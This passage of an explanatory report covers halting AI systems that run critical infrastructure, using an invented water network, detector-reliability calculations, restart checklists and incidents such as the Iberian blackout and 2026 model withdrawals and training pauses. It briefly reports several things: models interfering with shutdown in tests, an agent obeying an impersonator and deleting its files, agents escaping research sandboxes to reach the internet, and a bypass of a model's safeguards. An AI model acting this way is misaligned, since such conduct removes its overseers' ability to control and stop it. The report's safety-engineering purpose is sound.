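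*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that seeks its own shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful, because it stops instead of working. The barriers and the second goal are meant to solve this, though the AI might still waste effort looking for a way to shut down. More seriously, it might shut itself down in a harmful way, start other AI systems first to make sure it stays off, or delay while it prepares. Conitzer's informal proof that the scheme works relies on assumptions he calls "rather strong": designers anticipate every dangerous ability, abilities grow without large jumps, the AI goes straight for the button, and people stop building stronger systems once the AI has pressed it.

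For critical infrastructure, the worst problem may be dependence. Conitzer imagines an AI that works well for years, until people cannot do without it, and then finds a way to shut itself down. The city would survive this if its fallback controller still worked. But the city's monitor also halts the AI when a tank nears its limit, so an AI that scored highest by being halted could drain the tank to trigger a halt.

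### Obeying the wrong person

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found some models interfering with shutdown, at rates that varied greatly with the setting. Perez cautions that the test scenarios were artificial and show that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

He also describes the opposite fault in a deployed agent. A stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told the agent to stop. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges without checking who he was.

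Training an AI to accept stop orders more readily could make this fault worse. Under the ranking that Benavoli and colleagues propose, if the AI believed a forged stop order, it would rank obeying that order above the entire water supply. This is another reason to have the kill switch check signatures, so that the AI never has to judge a sender by name or tone of voice.

### A halt that works without the AI's cooperation

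None of these methods is reliable enough for the city to depend on it to protect the water supply. They are still worth using because an AI that does not resist is easier to halt, but the halt has to work even if these methods fail.

This is possible because an AI's output does nothing by itself. As Perez explains, a model that writes an email only produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the account has to send it. People can stop that program or take away its access, whatever the model produces. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to put shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's "reasoning loop", where the agent cannot tamper with them. It also recommends a range of responses, from slowing the agent down to pausing, isolating and terminating it.

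With the city's relay, the AI may request a halt when it detects a problem, but it should have no way to refuse or delay one. A reassuring summary from the AI could still prevent a halt as effectively as a disabled switch, so both the operators and the switch need readings that don't come from the AI.

The tank limits calculated earlier meet this standard because they assume the AI gives the worst possible commands until the old controller takes over. Staff can test the rest of the procedure on a simulated network by replacing the AI with a program that ignores every request to stop and keeps sending harmful commands. If the halt works with the real AI but fails with this program, it depends on the AI's cooperation.

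## How much availability should be given up for the ability to halt?

A halt mechanism can fail to halt the AI when it is dangerous (a failure on demand) or halt it when nothing dangerous is happening (a spurious trip). Most changes that make one of these errors rarer make the other more common. If the city's monitor halts the AI at the first odd pump command, it will catch more faults but also halt a healthy AI more often.

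*Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* points out that fail-safe design has the same drawback. A power failure opens the city's relay whether or not the AI is dangerous.

Spurious trips can cause harm, even though they usually leave the equipment in a safe state. The safety standard IEC 61508 classes them as safe failures, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU. But they can interrupt production, strain equipment, create dangers during the restart and make staff lose confidence in the safety system. Some are dangerous in themselves, such as an airbag that inflates while the car is moving.

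Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish a spurious trip, in which the safety system acts without cause, from a spurious shutdown, in which the process stops without cause. In the city, the old controller keeps a spurious trip from leading to a spurious shutdown.

### One, two or three detectors

Suppose the relay opens when a detector senses that the AI is pushing a tank towards its limit. The city can install several detectors and choose how many must trip before the relay opens. With two detectors, a one-out-of-two design halts the AI when either trips, and a two-out-of-two design halts it only when both do.

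In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand derive the standard approximations for the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). For one detector it is λT/2, as for the kill switch earlier, where λ is now the rate of dangerous undetected failures (hidden faults that disable a detector) and T is the time between tests. At time t after a test, the probability that two independent detectors are both broken is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. This is a third higher than the square of the single detector's average, because the two detectors' probabilities of being broken peak at the same time, just before a test.

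Let s be the rate at which each detector gives false alarms, and r the time it takes to repair one. If either of two detectors can halt the AI, spurious trips occur at a rate of 2s. If both must agree, a spurious trip occurs only when one detector gives a false alarm while the other is still waiting for repair, so the rate is 2s × sr.

| Design | Failure on demand | Spurious trips per hour |
|---|---|---|
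| One detector | λT/2 | s |
| One-out-of-two | (λT)²/3 | 2s |
| Two-out-of-two | λT | 2s²r |
| Two-out-of-three | (λT)² | 6s²r |

This example assumes a dangerous undetected failure rate of 2 per million hours, a test every year (8,760 hours), 5 false alarms per million hours and a 24-hour repair.

| Design | Failure on demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 114 | One every 23 years |
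| One-out-of-two | 1 in 9,800 | One every 11 years |
| Two-out-of-two | 1 in 57 | One every 95,000 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 1 in 3,300 | One every 32,000 years |

With two detectors, the city has to choose which error to reduce. One-out-of-two makes failure on demand about 86 times rarer than with a single detector, but doubles the spurious trips. Two-out-of-two nearly eliminates spurious trips, but doubles the probability of failure on demand. Two-out-of-three does better than a single detector on both, because it still works correctly when one detector is dead or gives false alarms.

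These figures leave out the time that detectors spend disconnected for repair. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, staff disconnect both detectors in a one-out-of-two system for a month whenever they find one broken. Those repairs leave the plant unprotected for 57 times as long, on average, as the hidden faults do. The city should keep the working detector connected or hand the pumps to the old controller until the repair is finished.

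### Failures with a shared cause

A spurious trip once in 95,000 years is hard to believe, because that figure was calculated as if detectors fail independently. Two detectors from the same factory may have the same defect, and a technician who miscalibrates one will probably miscalibrate the other. Engineers call the resulting failures common-cause failures. A simple way to include them is to assume that a fraction β of each detector's failures affects all the detectors at once. This adds βλT/2 to the probability of failure on demand and βs to the rate of spurious trips. The remaining failures are still treated as independent.

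If β, the fraction of failures that channels share, is 5 percent, the probability of failure on demand rises from 1 in 9,800 to 1 in 1,900 for one-out-of-two, and from 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 1,400 for two-out-of-three. Shared failures account for 83 percent of the new one-out-of-two probability and 61 percent of the new two-out-of-three probability. They also cause nearly all the spurious trips in the two designs that require agreement, each of which now has one about every 450 years.

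Adding more detectors of the same kind hardly helps. Even with ten detectors, any one of which could halt the AI, the probability of failure on demand would stay at about 1 in 2,300. Monthly testing would reduce it to about 1 in 27,000, provided the test can reveal a fault that the detectors share.

The 5 percent figure is the least certain number in the calculation and has the most influence on the result. According to *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, which analyses failure reports from the Norwegian oil and gas industry, engineers often assume such a fraction, but few outside the nuclear industry have systematically studied how often shared failures happen.

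### Several copies of one AI

Suppose the city asks three copies of a language model to check the AI's commands, and halts the AI if at least two object. Each copy misses one dangerous command in 100. If their mistakes were independent, the group would miss about one in 3,400. But copies with the same training, instructions and data tend to miss the same commands. If half of each copy's misses are shared, the group misses about one in 200, and if all are shared, it misses one in 100, the same as a single copy.

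Randomness in the model's answers helps only with mistakes that another attempt might avoid. If nothing in the model's training taught it about pressure surges, a hundred copies will probably approve a command that causes one. The copies can also all raise the same false alarm, for example by mistaking unusual pumping during a heat wave for a fault. If the AI that runs the pumps is based on the same model, the copies may find its worst plans reasonable for the same reason it proposed them.

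Programs written by different people do not necessarily fail independently either. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) showed this with the 27 programs mentioned earlier. The programmers came from two universities and worked without communicating, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later reported that the programs were individually very reliable. But they failed together often enough that Knight and Leveson, as quoted by the engineer and blogger Ganssle, rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

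They limited this conclusion to the one problem their programmers had worked on. After some supporters of the multi-version method criticised the experiment, the two researchers stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether failures were statistically independent. Several versions might therefore still be better than one, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reports that Hatton later showed they can be.

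*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists likely causes of shared failures, including ambiguous specifications and similar design approaches. Two AI models from different companies may also share these causes, because they may have learned from much of the same text. They are still likely to differ more than two copies of one model.

A cruder detector that works differently can be a better backup than a second copy of a good one. Suppose the city pairs its detector with a mechanical float switch that fails ten times as often but shares no causes of failure with it. If either device can halt the AI, the probability that both fail when needed is about 1 in 1,000. A second copy of the city's detector would do better only if it shared fewer than about a tenth of its failures with the first.

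Safeguards that start out different can also weaken together. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) analyses how a typical AI developer might oversee a coding agent on its own systems. The analysis is based on public documents, so its findings are possibilities rather than observations. One is that permissions, monitoring rules and human reviews all become laxer under the same pressures, such as alarm fatigue and the wish to work faster. A dangerous change might then pass all three.

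### The halting threshold

When a detector raises an alarm, somebody has to decide whether the evidence justifies a halt, or set a rule in advance. Let p be the probability that the AI has a dangerous fault, H the harm that a halt would avoid if it does, and C the cost of stopping. Letting the AI continue costs pH on average, and halting it costs C whether or not there is a fault. The city should therefore halt the AI when

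pH > C, or p > C/H.

H includes only harm that the halt can still prevent, so overdosed water already in the pipe does not count.

Suppose a halt would avoid $2 million in harm if the AI has a dangerous fault. If the old controller is ready to take over, a one-day halt costs $5,000 in electricity and staff time, so halting is worthwhile when the probability of such a fault exceeds 5,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 0.25 percent. Without a fallback, halting the AI stops the pumps for a day and the tanks run dry. The halt then costs $1 million, which raises the threshold to 50 percent.

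Suppose the AI develops a dangerous fault on one day in 1,000. The monitor raises an alarm on 90 percent of those days and on 1 percent of healthy days. In 100,000 days, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so the probability that an alarm indicates a dangerous fault is 90 ÷ 1,089, or 8.3 percent.

With the old controller ready, this probability is more than 30 times the threshold, so the city should halt the AI even though eleven out of twelve such halts will be unnecessary. Without a fallback, the same alarm does not justify a halt. A second alarm from an independent monitor of the same quality would raise the probability to 89 percent and justify halting with or without a fallback, while an alarm from a copy of the first monitor would barely change the probability.

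The rule is a simplification because it compares halting now with not halting at all. If tank levels change slowly, an operator might do better to spend ten minutes checking a gauge first. The rule also requires putting a price on harm, which is hard when people might die. But the city can try a range of prices, and if the fallback is cheap, the decision will often be the same for all of them.

The city can also use these costs to choose its detectors. This table shows the average yearly cost of missed faults and spurious trips if the AI develops a dangerous fault on one day in 1,000.

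It assumes that 5 percent of each detector's failures are shared, and it leaves out the price of the detectors.

| Design | With the old controller ready | Without a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | $6,600 | $50,200 |
| One-out-of-two | $810 | $85,800 |
| Two-out-of-two | $12,500 | $14,700 |
| Two-out-of-three | $530 | $2,700 |

If the city can afford only two detectors, how it should connect them depends on whether the old controller is ready to take over. If it is, either detector should be able to halt the AI. If not, the city should require both to agree before a halt and accept more missed faults. In both cases, a third detector is worth buying if it saves more than it costs.

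Without a fallback, spurious trips in a one-out-of-two design would stop the pumps for about two hours a year on average, compared with about three minutes for two-out-of-three. With a working fallback, the city loses no pumping time in either case. It loses only some of the AI's availability, which matters far less than the availability of water.

### The Iberian blackout

A halt that makes sense for one machine can harm the system it belongs to. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after generators disconnected one after another, many of them to protect their own equipment. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the sequence, and AI plays no part in its explanation.

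The trouble began with rising voltage. Many generators help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When voltage gets too high, a generator's protection disconnects it to prevent damage. The generator then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and the next generator disconnects.

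At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, the area around Badajoz lost another 727 megawatts, and several provinces lost 928 more almost immediately. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, some for as long as 16 hours.

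According to Power Magazine, some generators disconnected at voltages below the limits in the applicable rules, and some did so without a delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.

Automatic defence plans also worked as designed and failed to stop the collapse. They disconnect customers when generation is too low, but this emergency came from excess voltage. Operators had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but they had to connect it by hand and ran out of time.

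The panel found no single cause, so better protection settings alone might not have prevented the blackout. Still, the halting threshold helps to explain how poor settings can come about. A generator's owner pays for damaged equipment if the protection acts too late, but bears only a small part of the cost of a blackout if it acts too early. C can be enormous for the whole grid but is small for the owner, who therefore has little reason to avoid an early disconnection.

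The city's districts could fail in a similar way. Suppose each district's monitor halts the AI when pressure falls, and the old controller then pumps at full power. This draws more water from the shared main, which lowers the pressure in the next district and trips its monitor. Within minutes, all ten districts could be competing for the same water, even though the AI had no fault.

A short delay before each halt would keep brief dips from triggering one, but it would also give a faulty AI more time to act. In the hilly district's tank, a ten-minute delay would reduce the AI's operating range by 75 cubic metres. The city can justify a delay for pressure dips but probably not for chlorine. The city also needs someone to check all the monitors' settings together. The panel recommends a similar check for generators, and an investigation of every unexpected disconnection in normal operation,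 to find faulty settings before they contribute to a larger incident.

### Growing dependence

The cost of halting an AI usually rises the longer people use it. Operators lose practice, the old controller's settings go out of date, and other departments start to rely on the AI's forecasts. Suppose these changes raise the cost of a one-day halt from $5,000 to $250,000 over five years. The probability of a fault needed to justify a halt then rises from 0.25 percent to 12.5 percent. An alarm that indicates an 8.3 percent chance of a fault no longer justifies a halt, even though the AI is as dangerous as before.

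This can happen without anyone deciding on it. Each new use of the AI saves money for the department that adopts it, while the whole city bears the higher cost of a halt. Carlucci and colleagues also found that the safety plans AI developers publish name someone who may expand a system's deployment, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. Developers may have such a person internally, but outsiders cannot check.

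Carlucci and colleagues write safety rules by describing a dangerous condition and requiring the system to stay out of it. For dependence on AI, the rule would be that deployment must never create dependencies that block rollback or shutdown. They also add a second rule for what to do if the first one fails. Here, staff who discover such a dependency would have to build a fallback or reduce the AI's role until they have one.

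A company that took the constraint's "never" literally might give up useful work that no simpler system can do. The constraint also leaves unclear when a dependency counts as blocking a shutdown, since a high enough cost can prevent a halt as effectively as a missing switch. The city could instead limit the cost of halting. To be able to act on a 1 percent probability of a $2 million harm, it would have to ensure that a halt never costs more than $20,000. Staff would estimate how each new use of the AI would affect that cost before approving it, and measure the actual cost in the yearly drills.

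### Could a mandatory switch cause a disaster?

The lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argued against the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, in a July 2026 Washington Examiner article titled *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*. They think a mandatory switch would not fix the problem that worries its supporters and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They prefer rules on testing, secure design and resilience. In their opening scenario, an AI changes the passwords on its own servers and then attacks air traffic control and the power grid, so a switch that needed those passwords could not stop it.

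CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece by a different writer, argues that as AI agents spread through banks, power grids and water systems, a mandatory switch would build a point of failure into all of them. Like NVIDIA, the piece cites the Clipper Chip, but it acknowledges that the chip endangered the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch endangers the availability of the AI.

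A halt could cause a disaster whether it happened by accident, through an attack, or on a justified order that nobody had prepared for. The risk depends heavily on how many users share one switch. Suppose 1,000 water companies use the same AI model. If each has its own switch, and each switch trips by mistake about once in 20 years, there will be about 50 separate halts a year, and neighbouring companies can send staff and water tankers. A single central switch with the same error rate also causes an average of 50 company halts a year, but they come all at once, with all 1,000 companies halting together about once in 20 years, so none has staff or tankers to spare for its neighbours.

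Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, replies that the government can already cause a sudden halt but has no gentler option. He points to the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model. He says officials had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". The bill would require companies to be able to slow their models down as well as shut them off.

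Partial halts address much of the objection. A provider could block only the dangerous ability, such as help with hacking, or cut off only the accounts involved, while water companies keep their service. This lowers C, so officials can act on weaker evidence and do less damage if they are wrong. But slowing down a model that controls machinery can be worse than halting it. If the city's AI took 50 minutes instead of five to choose commands, the pumps would be following outdated commands, and the old controller would do better. A slowdown order should therefore trigger the fallback at such sites.

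Fallbacks address more of Bambauer and Nguyen's warning about mandatory kill switches. A water company that can manage without its AI will survive a mistaken halt. It will also survive an ordinary server failure or a supplier's bankruptcy, which no kill-switch law can prevent. The resilience that Bambauer and Nguyen want would therefore make a mandatory switch safer too. But their warning applies fully to a law that requires the switch and not a fallback, because the first real order to halt might stop services that have never run without the AI.

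The risk that someone steals control of the switch is harder to remove. If the switch can cut off only a tenth of a model's customers every 15 minutes, a thief can do limited harm before somebody notices. But a legitimate order would then take two and a quarter hours to reach the last group. That may be acceptable for a model that gives poor pumping advice, but it is far too slow for one that is breaking into other companies' computers. Providers would still need a way to halt the model for all customers at once, with stricter checks on who can use it.

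## When and how may a halted system be switched back on?

After most halts, someone eventually has to restart the AI, and the plant too if it stopped. A restart puts a system under loads that are rare in normal operation, sometimes before anyone has fixed the fault that caused the halt.

### Why restarts are risky

Demand builds up while a system is off. Suppose the invented city's pumps stop for six hours at average demand, so the tanks lose six hours of supply. If the pumps can deliver at most 1.3 times average demand, then

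recovery time = backlog ÷ (capacity − demand) = 6 ÷ (1.3 − 1) = 20 hours.

During the evening peak, when demand is also 1.3 times the average, the tanks don't refill at all. In districts where the taps ran dry, residents will also fill bathtubs and bottles as soon as the water returns.

Components may also need one another to start. A pump controller might load its settings from a computer room cooled by water from those same pumps. Such a loop is easy to miss while everything is running.

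The original fault may also still be there. Restarting a program clears its memory, which often makes the symptoms go away for a while, and operators can easily mistake this for a repair.

### Starting a power grid from nothing

A black start is the recovery of a grid from a total blackout. Most large power stations need outside electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control computers run on it. Operators therefore begin with a few stations that can start without it, such as hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel generators. One of these stations sends power to a larger one, which can then start its generators.

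The operators reconnect customers in small blocks, because a small grid can tolerate only a small mismatch between supply and demand. Each block may draw more power than it did before the blackout. If refrigerators normally run a third of the time, only a third of them are on at any moment, but after several hours without power they have all warmed up and start together. Operators usually build several islands of supply this way. Before joining two islands, they have to match the voltage, frequency and timing of the alternating current, or the connection could damage generators and black out both islands again.

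After the Iberian blackout, operators did not have to rely on such stations alone, because they could also draw power from France and Morocco.

### Google Cloud and Amazon

On 12 June 2025, an emergency switch at Google Cloud worked, but the restart that followed caused further trouble. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's full incident report. A program called Service Control checks each request to Google's cloud services, for example to see whether the customer is within a usage limit. In May, Google had added a feature to it with a hidden fault. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields reached databases around the world within seconds and triggered the fault, which made Service Control crash repeatedly in every region.

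Engineers found the cause within ten minutes, and within 40 minutes of the first crash they had turned off the new feature everywhere, using a "red button" built for that purpose. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Engineers had to slow down the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases, and full recovery in the us-central1 region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) suggests that such a weakness is probably hard to find in tests because the system rarely runs in the condition that exposes it.

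At Amazon, the recovery took much longer than the original failure. Late on 19 October 2025, two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other and erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Customers could reach the database again by 2:40 a.m., just under three hours later, but they had trouble starting new virtual servers until 1:50 p.m., about 11 hours after that.

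*Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains the delay. One system has to keep renewing a lease on each physical server, and many leases had expired while the database was down. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all, which took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines to clear their queues. By 5:28, every server had a lease again.

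New servers could now start, but some had no working connection because another system had a backlog of network settings to deliver. Automatic health checks on these servers alternated between failing and passing, and in response the software kept taking healthy equipment out of service. Engineers turned off part of this automation at 9:36. The network backlog cleared an hour later, and from 11:23 the engineers gradually lifted the limits on new requests.

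After the program erased the address, Amazon disabled it worldwide and said it would fix the fault before turning the program back on. Amazon is also building tests for the lease recovery.

### Limited admission and randomised delays

A system can work at full speed during a restart and finish nothing. Suppose it can complete 1,000 renewals a minute, and each attempt expires after four minutes. If 6,000 attempts arrive together and the system works on all of them at once, they need six minutes, so they all expire and start again. If it instead uses limited admission and accepts only 3,000 at a time, the first batch finishes in three minutes and the second in another three. Google used limited admission again after an outage in its London region in October 2026, which Google Cloud (2026) lists as lasting just over six hours. According to a copy of the incident report on DrDroid's website,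 engineers restarted the core systems first and then let traffic back in gradually so that waiting jobs could clear.

Limited admission needs a coordinator that counts requests and can refuse them, but randomised delays do not. In the usual version, exponential backoff, a program that fails to connect waits for a random time up to some maximum, and doubles the maximum after each failure. Suppose 10,000 programs are trying to reach a database that can answer 100 requests a second. If they all retry every second, the load is 100 times the database's capacity. Once the maximum wait reaches 128 seconds, the attempts are spread over that time, at about 78 a second. Without the randomness, all the programs would wait exactly 128 seconds and retry at the same moment. According to Google's report, Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff.

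The city has only a few dozen pumps, so a fixed starting order is better than a random one. It lets staff start the hospital's pump first and watch each pump settle before starting the next.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A slow restart doesn't show that the original fault has gone. Aviation regulators deal with this by setting conditions that an aircraft type must meet before it returns to service. The best-known case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, grounded the type on 13 March 2019, after several other countries had done so.

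Investigators traced both crashes largely to MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor was wrong, and the software kept pushing the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it.

The new software compares readings from two sensors, activates only once per event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls. The FAA also required changes to the wiring and new simulator training for pilots.

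**Independent check.** FAA engineers and test pilots examined Boeing's work, and a panel that included experts from NASA and the US Air Force reviewed it. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil did their own reviews. In June 2019, simulator tests revealed a separate computer fault that could also push the nose down, so Boeing had to expand the repair to cover it.

The FAA lifted the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Airlines still had to modify each aircraft, test its sensors and fly it without passengers before returning it to service.

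Airlines could wait 20 months because they had other aircraft. A city whose AI has no fallback would face great pressure to restart sooner. The repair to MCAS was also a set of rules that engineers could state and test one by one, which is rarely possible for a retrained model. The approval did not guarantee that the aircraft was free of unrelated faults. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing.

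### The return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

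In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but the company believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed this. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, and argued that the finding did not justify a recall.

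Anthropic still made a repair by training a new classifier (a smaller AI that screens requests), which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

The models came back in steps. On 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5, the less protected model, to return, but only to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and that model was available worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

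This took 19 days and had the same elements as the return of the 737 MAX. But Boeing and the regulators eventually agreed on what was wrong, whereas Anthropic never accepted that the bypass was dangerous. Most of what outsiders know about the government's tests comes from Anthropic. Perez calls the return "sequenced and conditioned on evidence", and found that none of the 40 AI governance instruments he surveyed fully specifies when a halted system may resume.

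### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 affected research and training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running its most capable models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then decided job by job what could resume. Jobs that ran model-written code needed stronger isolation, and training or tests with tools needed automatic monitoring, which added roughly 20 percent to the computing costs of the work it covered. OpenAI gave safety research priority when moving work to the new environments.

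OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs provided evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, with some smaller experiments still on hold.

About three weeks later, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and reports that it expected to need more pauses. This pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During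 the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI says that it fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming. It also barred the models from the internet.

Deliberate attacks give much better evidence than a week without incidents, but OpenAI set the conditions, ran the tests and judged the results itself. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other vulnerabilities in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A model still got through in September, although the safeguards OpenAI had described in August already included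 tighter network isolation.

OpenAI has since made a working halt mechanism a condition for running frontier research. According to a November 2026 Russian-language article in The Insider, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, each research job must now get permission from a central service before the model produces output, and any job in which the model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. If the service fails, the models stay blocked until staff restore it.

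On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), it moved the start from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with progress on safety. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller research continues, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes. Anthropic's condition for starting is looser than the FAA's, and the company itself decides when it has met that condition.

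### A restart checklist for the water network

If the pumps stopped, staff should restart them under the old controller and leave the AI off.

1. Confirm that the reason for stopping has gone, that the water is safe, and that nobody is working on a pump.
2. Delete stored commands and schedules, including the AI's.
3. Check that power, communications, sensors and chlorine dosing work without the pumps.
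4. Start one pump at a time, slowly, beginning with the hospital's district. Fill empty pipes gradually to let the air out.
5. Wait for steady pressure and a clean water sample before opening the next district.
6. Refill the tanks overnight, when demand is low.

Returning the AI is a separate decision, which can wait as long as the old controller copes.

1. Write down the cause of the halt and the evidence for it. If nobody found a cause, say so.
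2. Test the repair against the recorded fault, then repeat all the earlier tests.
3. Have someone who did not make the repair check it.
4. Test the kill switch, the monitor and the handover to the old controller.
5. Start the AI with current readings, because its memory describes the network as it was before the halt.
6. Wait until every tank is well inside its limits.
7. Choose the stage at which the AI will re-enter, and have the person responsible for that stage's gate sign.

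The first item in the second list will often be a problem because most of the monitor's alarms are false, so there is usually no cause for engineers to find. They still need evidence before restarting, because the chance of a dangerous fault after an alarm is 8.3 percent, far above the city's halting threshold of 0.25 percent. If engineers run a check that would catch 90 percent of such faults and it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.9 percent, which is still too high. If a second, independent check of the same quality also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.09 percent, and engineers can switch the AI back on.

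### Returning at an earlier stage

After a real fault, the AI should go back to an earlier stage of its activation, because the record that justified its old authority belongs to a system that has since failed. Suppose engineers are 80 percent sure that their repair worked, and that the fault would otherwise appear about once every 500 hours. After 1,000 hours without it, the probability that the fault is still there is

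0.2e^(−2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2e^(−2)) = 3.3 percent.

Engineers can collect these fault-free hours in one district with a limiter in place, so that few people are affected if the repair failed. If the fault appears only once every 10,000 hours, however, 1,000 fault-free hours lower the probability that the repair failed only from 20 percent to 18. Engineers then have to recreate the conditions that caused the fault, in replay or a simulator.

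The right stage depends on why the AI stopped.

| Reason for the halt | Where the AI re-enters |
|---|---|
| Lost permission signal, with no sign of a fault | A few hours in shadow mode, then its old authority, one district at a time |
| Alarm with no cause found, after two clean checks | A day in shadow mode, then its old authority, one district at a time |
| Faulty sensor, now replaced | Two weeks in shadow mode, then narrow limits in the affected district |
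| Fault in a new version, now rolled back | Shadow mode, then narrow limits in one district |
| Fault in the model, now retrained | Replay of recorded data |
| Real fault with an unknown cause | Advice only, until engineers find the cause |

A full return from replay takes about 20 months under the city's gates. If every halt required this, operators would hesitate to halt the AI, so the quick routes in the first two rows also make operators more willing to use the kill switch. Managers should set these rules before the first halt, while nobody is waiting for the AI to come back.

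## Who may order a halt, and what does the law require?

Unless a halt is automatic, someone has to order it, and people often fail to use a stop within reach. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

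The riders were probably not just indifferent, because two of them pulled at him briefly before moving on. Perez also cites research on camera footage of public conflicts, in which at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten. The riders may not have thought of the button. That cannot explain the behaviour of the pilots mentioned earlier, who know the rule and have practised the alternative but still continue about 97 percent of unstable landing approaches. Most of those landings presumably end well, so pilots learn from experience that continuing is safe. An operator who has seen a hundred false alarms from an AI monitor learns in much the same way that ignoring an alarm is safe.

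### What the decision needs

Perez divides a stop into four parts: a technical means of stopping, somebody with the authority to use it, a trigger (the evidence needed to justify a stop), and a rule about whose knowledge counts. All four are obvious for an escalator, but people may disagree about each one for an AI.

Under American workplace rules for chemical plants, which Perez cites, a plant's written procedures must state which conditions require an emergency shutdown and assign the shutdown to qualified operators.

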